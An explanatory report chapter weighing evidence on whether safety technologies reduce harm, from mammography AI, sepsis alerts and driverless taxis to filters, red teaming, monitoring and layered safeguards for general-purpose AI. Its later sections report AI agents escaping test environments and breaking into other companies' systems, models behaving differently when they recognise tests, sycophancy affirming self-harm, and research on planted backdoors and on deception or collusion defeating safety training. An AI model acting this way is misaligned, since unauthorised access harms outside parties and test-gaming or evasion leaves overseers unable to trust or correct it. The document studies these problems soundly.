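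The way radiologists use the software probably affects whether it helps. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) describes a British trial that compared one radiologist using the older kind of software with two radiologists working without it. AuntMinnie's *NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading* reports that they performed comparably. So the software could apparently replace a second reader in Britain, even though it added nothing for American radiologists.

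Better software probably matters too. One British radiologist using the old product only matched two radiologists working without it, while Swedish radiologists using the new product found more cancers than two did. But these results came from different women in different programmes, and MASAI changed the software and the procedure together. Separating their effects would require a third group, in which two radiologists read every mammogram with the AI's marks.

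Some of the evidence may already be out of date, because MASAI used version 1.7 of the software, which has since been updated. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares that version with version 2.1 on past Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which screening had missed, the share was 44.5%, compared with 45.0% before. The update therefore seems to be a clear improvement only for cancers that radiologists find anyway.

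It is also uncertain how well the result will transfer. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research up to 2025, found that the accuracy of such systems varies so much between studies that each screening programme needs to test its own. In November 2026, England began a larger trial that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

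### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It can kill quickly, so hospitals want software that warns them before a patient is obviously ill. Epic, a large supplier of hospital records software, built a model to do this, and hundreds of American hospitals installed it before anyone outside the company had tested it.

In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published an independent test of Epic's sepsis model, using 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sánchez reports that the model missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, and that only 12% of its alerts were correct. Its overall score was 0.63, which means that, given one patient with sepsis and one without, it would rate the first as higher risk 63% of the time. Guessing at random would achieve 50%. Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model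 before using it. Wong's team measured the model's accuracy, so their study does not show whether using it left patients worse off.

A later Michigan study suggests why such a model can look better than it is. Fahad Kamran and colleagues (2024) found that Epic's model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. The figure fell to 62% when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood. Much of the model's apparent skill may therefore have come from signs in the records that doctors already suspected an infection.

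The most encouraging result for a learned sepsis system comes from Roy Adams and colleagues (2022), who studied another product, TREWS, at five American hospitals. They looked at 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. Patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had a risk of dying in hospital 3.3 percentage points lower than the other patients, after adjustment for how ill they were.

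This study did measure deaths, but every patient it compared was on a ward with the system. It compared quick responses with slow ones, and a quick response might mean that the ward was well staffed or the patient's illness was easy to recognise. Suchi Saria, who led the research, also founded a company that sells the system. Aaron Boussina and colleagues (2024) reported a fall of 1.9 percentage points in sepsis deaths after two emergency departments in San Diego introduced a different learned system, but theirs was a before-and-after study, with the same weaknesses as such studies of prescribing software.

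A randomised trial in Saudi Arabia has shown that a sepsis alert based on a written rule, rather than a learned system, can reduce deaths. Yaseen Arabi and colleagues (2024) introduced the alert to 45 wards in random order. It went off when a patient had at least two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. After adjustment, deaths in hospital within 90 days were 15% lower with the alert (95% interval 7% to 23%). The trial overlapped with the COVID-19 pandemic, so the effect in ordinary times is less certain. Still, a hospital choosing a sepsis product could reasonably ask the seller of a learned system for evidence that it works better than this rule.

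Epic released a new version of its model in 2022 and recommended that hospitals fit it to their own patients' records, which is a sensible response to distribution shift. Wong's figures describe the old version, so they are a reason to test the new one but do not measure its performance. The favourable result for TREWS remains, but it cannot show how many patients would have died without the system.

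### Colonoscopy without the software

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Learned software can watch the video and draw a box around a possible growth. Sánchez describes a trial with 685 patients in which the software raised the share of patients with at least one detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. In a second trial, with 1,058 patients, the share rose from 20.3% to 29.1%. The gain in the first trial was mostly in growths smaller than a centimetre, and neither trial measured cancers or deaths.

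In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported that experienced doctors at four Polish centres who had got used to the software found adenomas less often without it than they had before it was introduced. In the three months before the centres introduced it, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined with the software off. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

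This is the loss of skill that Bainbridge warned about, or possibly a loss of attention in doctors who had come to expect a box on the screen. But the patients may also have changed between the two periods. After the software arrived, the centres decided by date which examinations would use it. In those examinations, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, which is below their earlier rate without it. Either the doctors had lost more skill than the software could make up for, or the later patients had fewer adenomas.

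Workload is another possible cause, because tired or hurried doctors find less. The centres carried out 1,382 of these examinations in the later period, including those done with the software, compared with 795 before. Sánchez adds that the study lasted only a few months in one country and cannot show whether any loss persists. In his review, last updated in August 2026, he found no other study that directly measured this kind of skill loss. A better test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without the software for several months, then compare how both groups perform without it.

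Even if the Polish result is right, the software could still do more good than harm. Suppose it adds 14.4 percentage points to detection when it is on, as in the first trial, and costs 6 points when it is off. Detection then improves overall as long as doctors use it in more than 29% of examinations:

6 / (14.4 + 6) ≈ 0.29

With the smaller gain from the second trial, they would need to use it in about 41%. These figures come from different hospitals, so they are only a guide. Patients would be most at risk at a clinic whose doctors trained with the software elsewhere and now have to work without it.

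### Driverless taxis

Waymo's taxis have no driver to lose skill or stop paying attention. IIHS, the insurers' institute, found the 81% reduction in injury crashes per mile, but much of the older evidence came from Waymo itself. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for the company, analysed 56.7 million miles and found 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. A 2024 study of liability claims by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found two injury claims against Waymo's cars over 25.3 million miles, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers.

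Those results depend on how researchers estimate the human crash rate they use as a benchmark. Waymo has to report even minor crashes to regulators, while NHTSA estimates that the police never hear about 60% of human crashes that damage only property and 32% of those that injure someone. A comparison with raw police records would therefore make Waymo look worse than it is, so Kusano's team raised the human figures. They also limited the benchmark to the same areas and kinds of road, since a taxi that stays on city streets faces different risks from a car on a motorway.

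The average human driver is also a fairly low standard, because the average includes drunk drivers, teenagers and people in old cars without automatic emergency braking. Swiss Re made a stricter comparison with people driving recent models, and Waymo still had 90% fewer injury claims. That is evidence against the idea that Waymo's advantage comes mostly from having newer cars, but it does not show how the taxis compare with a sober, attentive driver.

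Deaths are much harder to judge than injuries because they are so rare. American drivers have about 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, so 56.7 million miles of ordinary driving would produce about 0.7. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 49% chance of covering that distance without a death (e^−0.71). By the rule for clean trials, Waymo would need about 240 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was below the human one. If its true rate were half the human rate, it would have only about a 22% chance of driving those 240 million miles without a death. The national rate also includes rural roads and motorways, so the right human rate to compare against is uncertain too.

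Deciding which deaths to count can also be difficult. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco crashed into vehicles stopped at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. A count of fatal crashes involving Waymo includes this one, although a driver in the Waymo's position, human or automated, could have done little to prevent it.

Waymo's safety record is not evidence that other companies' driverless cars are safe. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked but hit her. It then tried to pull over, as its designers intended after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, later gave up the taxi business.

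### Which results fit the older mechanisms?

In the Cruise accident, a protection created its own hazard. Pulling over is usually the safest thing to do after a crash, and the manoeuvre worked as designed, but the software's estimate of the pedestrian's position was wrong. Leveson's account of controllers that act on a false picture of the process applies directly. A fault that Waymo found in 2025 fits the older research on common-cause failures. Its cars sometimes drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Because the cars ran the same software, Waymo had to recall about 3,000 of them at once.

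False alarms undermined the first mammogram software and Epic's sepsis model, much as they undermine hospital monitors. Both systems raised many false alarms because few of the patients they checked had the condition, and a device without machine learning would have the same problem.

Over-reliance is harder to assess, because experiments have shown worse results than field use. In one experiment Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers dropped from 82.3% to 45.5%. But the suggestions were wrong in 12 of the 40 test cases, far more often than a real product's would be. Losing about 60 points on 30% of cases lowers the inexperienced readers' overall accuracy by 18 points. If only 2%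 of suggestions were wrong, the same loss would lower it by 1.2 points, which a useful system could easily offset. This may be why over-reliance did not spoil the Swedish trial's results, although the trial did not measure how often radiologists followed bad advice.

Waymo's results do not fit the more pessimistic older research. Its cars perform a complex task among unpredictable people, but injuries fell by more than they did with most of the simpler devices in earlier chapters. Risk compensation could still appear, for example if pedestrians learn to step out in front of a car that always stops. But Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, so these crashes would have to become more than five times as frequent to cancel the gain (1 / 0.19 ≈ 5.3).

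Engineers can build a surrogate measure into a learned system itself, a problem with no close counterpart in brakes or alarms, where a surrogate could mislead the people evaluating the device. Sánchez describes software that American health organisations used to choose patients for extra care. Its developers had fitted it to predict how much each patient would cost, as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software tended to pass over Black patients. In a simulation, predicting illness directly raised the share of Black patients among those chosen for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The software had predicted costs accurately, so testing that accuracy would not have revealed the fault.

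## Do the safety tools built for AI systems reduce harm?

Researchers can judge a cancer detector or a driverless taxi by counting cancers or crashes. General-purpose AI models are harder to judge because people use them for almost anything. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell models that answer questions, write software and, as "agents", carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. To keep these models from causing harm or helping someone else cause it, developers train them towards desired behaviour, filter their inputs and outputs, attack them in tests, score them on benchmarks and monitor them in use. Most published results describe how the model or the safety tool performed, and very few describe what happened to people afterwards.

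### What developers measure

A developer first trains a model to predict text, then trains it further to behave as the developer wants. In the most common method, people rate the model's answers, and the training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Developers usually measure success by how often people, or another AI model, find the answers acceptable. But raters can mistake a persuasive answer for a true one, and they never learn what users did with the answers. Developers also don't fully get the behaviour they ask for. In October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the company said its current models do not yet fully reflect the document.

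A filter is a separate program, often a classifier, that checks users' requests or the model's answers and blocks those that look dangerous. Developers measure the share of harmful test requests it blocks and the share of innocent ones it blocks by mistake. Neither figure is the number of people who get dangerous help, because a determined user can reword a blocked request. Suppose a filter blocks 95% of harmful requests, and every new wording has an independent chance of getting through. Somebody who tries 100 wordings will almost certainly succeed:

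1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99

A better filter that blocks 99% of harmful requests lets through only a fifth as many, but the same person still has a 63% chance of success. The chance of success therefore falls by much less than the number of requests that get through. Real attempts are not independent, and a developer can close the account of someone who keeps trying, so the true chances could be much lower. Getting an answer also doesn't necessarily cause harm, since the answer may be wrong or easy to find in a library.

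In adversarial testing, or red teaming, testers try to make a model misbehave, as an attacker would. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding as many ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for such discoveries. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company built an automated system, compared its results with those of bounties run between April and September, and declared the goal complete in October, almost three months early. This comparison is a sensible way to judge a search method, but it doesn't measure harm. A longer list of weaknesses could mean better searching or a weaker filter, and finding a weakness protects people only if the company then fixes it.

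Tests can also cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The same month, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had accessed real companies' systems without authorisation, according to Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude*.

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks with a score. Scores on safety benchmarks can rise simply because models become more capable. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) gives the example of anomaly detection, which means noticing inputs unlike those in the training data. More accurate image classifiers also tend to be better at this, even if nobody tried to make them safer. A more capable model may be more dangerous in other ways, so a higher score does not show that total risk has fallen. Hendrycks and Mazeika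 recommend that researchers report the change in general ability next to the change in the safety score.

Some models can also tell when they are being tested and behave differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation of its safety assessment that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Monitoring takes place while a model works, so it is closer to the point where harm occurs than the other tools are. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes OpenAI's system, in which small detectors look for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity, other AI models read its reasoning and actions, and staff respond to alerts. When OpenAI replayed the recorded Hugging Face activity through it, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had left their test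 environment. That was more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, which would have given staff plenty of time to respond.

However, the replay covers a single incident, and OpenAI's engineers already knew what had happened when they ran it. The value of an alert also depends on how many false alerts the same staff must handle. A real event in September is better evidence. A model reached the live internet during training, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This shows that OpenAI can detect such a breach quickly, but nobody can say what damage, if any, the quick detection prevented.

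### Working safety features that protected nobody

Kroll and colleagues argue that all these measures describe individual components. In their view, developers often treat a good benchmark score, a filter or a round of red teaming as if it were safety, when it is closer to the reliability of a single valve. They accept that responsible design requires such properties. But a failed test protects nobody if managers release the product anyway, and Kroll and colleagues list safety reviewers' lack of veto power among the industry's common weaknesses.

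They make a similar criticism of keeping a "human in the loop", where a person is supposed to catch the machine's mistakes. If a medical chatbot recommends a drug that the patient should not take, the nurse who fails to notice gets the blame. The hospital can then say it had a safeguard, even if the nurse had neither the time nor the information to catch the error.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) makes the case with real accidents. It revisits *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an influential paper that treats accidents mainly as technical problems in machine learning, such as giving a system the wrong objective. In March 2018, one of Uber's experimental self-driving cars killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to identify her, and the operator behind the wheel had been looking at a phone. Uber's managers already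 had a tool for reviewing how operators behaved on their trips, but they rarely used it. American investigators blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture".

The Tesla in the 2016 Florida crash also had a working safety feature. The driver could override the automation at any moment, but he did not. Raji and Dobbe conclude that the main problem in both crashes was how people engaged with the safety feature.

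In the third case, a cancer centre in Houston spent $62 million over five years on an adviser based on IBM's Watson. Privacy law barred the system from using patients' records, so it learned from official guidelines and journal articles as a surrogate. Its advice was often too general to be useful, and the project ended before any doctor trusted it enough to use it on a patient.

Raji and Dobbe chose cases that had ended badly, so their sample can't show how often a working safety feature fails to protect people. None of the three cases involved a general-purpose language model. But Uber's unused tool still points to a risk with monitoring, which depends on somebody reading the alerts.

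### The case for better parts

Hendrycks and Mazeika agree that safety emerges from the whole system, but they take a more favourable view of individual safety tools. If accidents have many interacting causes, they argue, safety research need not lead directly to a prevented failure to be worthwhile. A tool can help indirectly. If researchers make a filter cheaper to run, more companies will install it, and if they make a monitor more accurate, its operators will suffer less from alarm fatigue. The causes of accidents they list also include safety culture, competition and the resources of a company's safety team.

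The two papers therefore agree that technical tools are useful but not enough. They differ more over which harms deserve attention. Hendrycks and Mazeika are concerned with catastrophes that future AI systems might cause, including human extinction, while Kroll and colleagues think such speculation distracts from systems already in use.

The argument from indirect benefits is a reasonable defence of doing the research, but it makes the results harder to check. If a tool helps mainly by improving everything around it, a study of that tool alone could miss the benefit, or fail to show that there is none. Researchers would have to compare total harm between companies or periods that differed in their whole approach to safety.

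In May 2026, more than 100 researchers, company employees and officials met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They treat safety tools as parts of a wider system that includes assessing risks beforehand, controlling models in use and preparing society for failures. They gave preparing society its own heading this year because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. They also judged that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that companies need stronger incentives to use those methods.

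If that is right, somebody should check whether companies use them. The Singapore group calls this assessing system safety, which covers a company's procedures and incentives as well as its models. An assessor would ask, for instance, what happens after an employee reports that a model is behaving strangely. The group found that such audits are "not common" in the AI industry. This is an expert judgement rather than a count, but it suggests that outsiders seldom examine the part of the system that Uber's tool depended on.

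### Do the layers fail together?

Developers know that each tool can fail, so they use several at once. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that if one layer fails, others will help prevent or limit the harm. OpenAI learned from the Hugging Face incident not to rely on sandboxing (confining a model to an isolated computer environment) alone. As with the chemical tank's protections, extra layers help less when they share more causes of failure.

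Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examine this for seven techniques that are meant to make a model's behaviour safe, mostly through training. The two most expensive would be hard to persuade companies to adopt. These are the other five:

- Human feedback is the method in which people rate a model's answers.
- AI feedback replaces most of the human raters with another model, which follows written principles.
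- Weak-to-strong training uses a weaker supervisor to train a more capable model, in the hope that the model will do better than its teacher.
- In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person picks the winner.
- Representation engineering finds the internal patterns that correspond to ideas such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens them.

Dung and Mai then ask whether each technique could fail under seven conditions:

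| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers will not pay much for safety | Holds | Holds | Holds | Unclear | Holds |
| Abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds |
| The model learns early in training to fake good behaviour | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds | May fail |
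| AI systems collude with each other | Holds | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds |
| Training on one narrow bad task spoils behaviour generally | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds |
| Checking an answer is as hard as producing it | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail |

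The first three techniques are cheap and fit easily into the way companies already train models, but they share five of the seven weaknesses. A company that used all three could still be unprotected if, say, its model had learned to fake good behaviour. Debate and representation engineering make a better pair, because only the last weakness clearly applies to both, though it is still unclear whether debate works in practice or combines well with current training methods. A mediocre technique with unusual weaknesses may therefore be more useful to a company than a good one that shares the weaknesses of its existing tools.

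Dung and Mai's analysis is theoretical, and they call it exploratory. Their ratings are judgements, and those for iterated amplification, in which people break hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems, are inconsistent with their text. The table shows no weakness to deception or collusion, but they write that the technique may be prone to both. Also, two techniques that could fail under the same condition will not necessarily fail on the same occasion.

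An experiment by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), which Dung and Mai cite, provides some direct evidence that different safety techniques can fail together. The researchers planted a hidden fault in a model that made it misbehave whenever a particular trigger appeared in its instructions. Human feedback, further training on good examples and adversarial training did not reliably remove the fault, even in combination. Because the fault was planted, the experiment cannot show how often such faults arise by themselves.

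Dung and Mai leave out monitoring and testing, which they expect to fail in different ways from training. That seems likely for a physical barrier, such as cutting a computer off from the internet. It is less clear for AI models that monitor other AI models, since both may have learned from similar data and have the same blind spots. Anthropic's risk report even includes Claude's review of the risk assessment.

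Growing capability could be another reason for several safety layers to fail together. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, says that OpenAI has found its models harder to monitor as they become more capable. More capable models may also be better at recognising tests, in which case the same improvement would weaken both monitoring and testing. Deadlines could also weaken several layers at once, because the same managers decide how much time and computing power each layer gets.

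### Do safeguards lead to faster releases?

Ships' captains used radar to keep to their timetables in fog, and AI companies might similarly use safeguards to release models that are more dangerous. Hendrycks and Mazeika mention this objection to safety research. In 2022 they thought many companies had no credible safety effort that could make them overconfident, but they advised the field to guard against a false sense of security in future.

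The leading companies now have written policies that link a model's abilities to the safeguards it needs. Several decisions from 2026 are on record:

- In August, OpenAI was rewriting its policy, the Preparedness Framework, after a model called Astra came close to the policy's "Critical" level for cyberattacks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the cost of the new monitoring at about 20% in extra computing.
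- In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model had reached that level, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI went ahead with a release under stronger safeguards.
- OpenAI later held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, and paused some of its internal training.
- By August, Anthropic had updated two thresholds in its own policy, one for models that automate AI research and the other for models that could help to develop new biological and chemical weapons.
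- Anthropic delayed the first stage of training new models by six weeks. According to InfoCom, the company said this decision was independent of any safety incident.

The third version of Anthropic's policy is more controversial. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, relays the critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that this version abandons the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it cannot show that the risks are under control. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, replied by listing costly steps the company had taken for safety, such as delaying its Mythos model and filtering biological content very strictly. Calvin and Amodei could both be right, because a company can still choose to delay a model after dropping its commitment to stop.

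The claim that safeguards caused any model to be released sooner is a contestable inference. Rewriting a policy just as a model approaches the policy's limit looks like the drift that Rasmussen described. But a company can also rewrite a policy to make it stricter, and OpenAI maintains that its new requirements slow its releases. Settling the question would require knowing whether OpenAI would have released Astra without safeguards, and the public record is consistent with either answer. If OpenAI would have kept the model private, the safeguards made the release possible, and any harm from the released model counts against them. If it would have released the model anyway, the safeguards could only help.

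In their latest proposal, OpenAI's leaders call for common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, InfoCom reports. The industry could adjust these limits as confidence in safety techniques grows, so better safeguards would permit more capable models, much as a safer road might get a higher speed limit. This could still leave people better off if the confidence is justified. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

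### Has any safeguard been linked to fewer harms?

No published study appears to link any of these tools to a measured reduction in real-world harm from general-purpose AI. The published evidence consists mostly of test scores, companies' accounts of their own incidents, and experiments that measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. The lack of a study is not evidence that the tools fail. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether criminals can misuse an AI system "depends on what safeguards its developers put in place, and how they test them", which is plausible.

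Counts exist for some harms, but they don't measure what a particular safeguard achieved. The Singapore group cites an estimate that realistic AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse rose by more than 26,000% between 2024 and 2025. Most reputable companies' models refuse requests for such material. The group attributes the rise largely to models that anyone can download and alter, and to some commercial services without effective safeguards. A filter can therefore work perfectly at one company while the harm moves elsewhere. Total harm might also have been higher without the filters.

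Better evidence is possible for harms that are fairly common. According to the Singapore group, OpenAI's tests in April 2025 reportedly missed that a model agreed with users too readily, which led it to affirm unhealthy behaviour in some of them, including self-harm. A company could introduce a safeguard against this to different groups of users in random order, as the Australian hospital did with its prescribing software. Suppose one user in 100,000 comes to serious harm each year, and the safeguard prevents a fifth of these cases. By the arithmetic used earlier for workplace injuries, a trial would need about 350 expected cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. That means following about 35 million users per group for a year, which only a very large service could manage. Learning what happened to them would be harder, because people seldom tell a chatbot company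 that they have been in hospital, and some would switch to a rival's product during the trial.

A trial of this kind could not work for a disaster such as an AI-assisted biological attack, because almost certainly neither group would record one. Developers have to argue from surrogate measures instead. Anthropic does this in its risk report, claiming, for example, that its precautions are likely to limit catastrophic harm from the kinds of misbehaviour it knows about. Thezvi reports that METR, which evaluates AI models, questioned the methodology of an Anthropic risk report but agreed that the risk was low.
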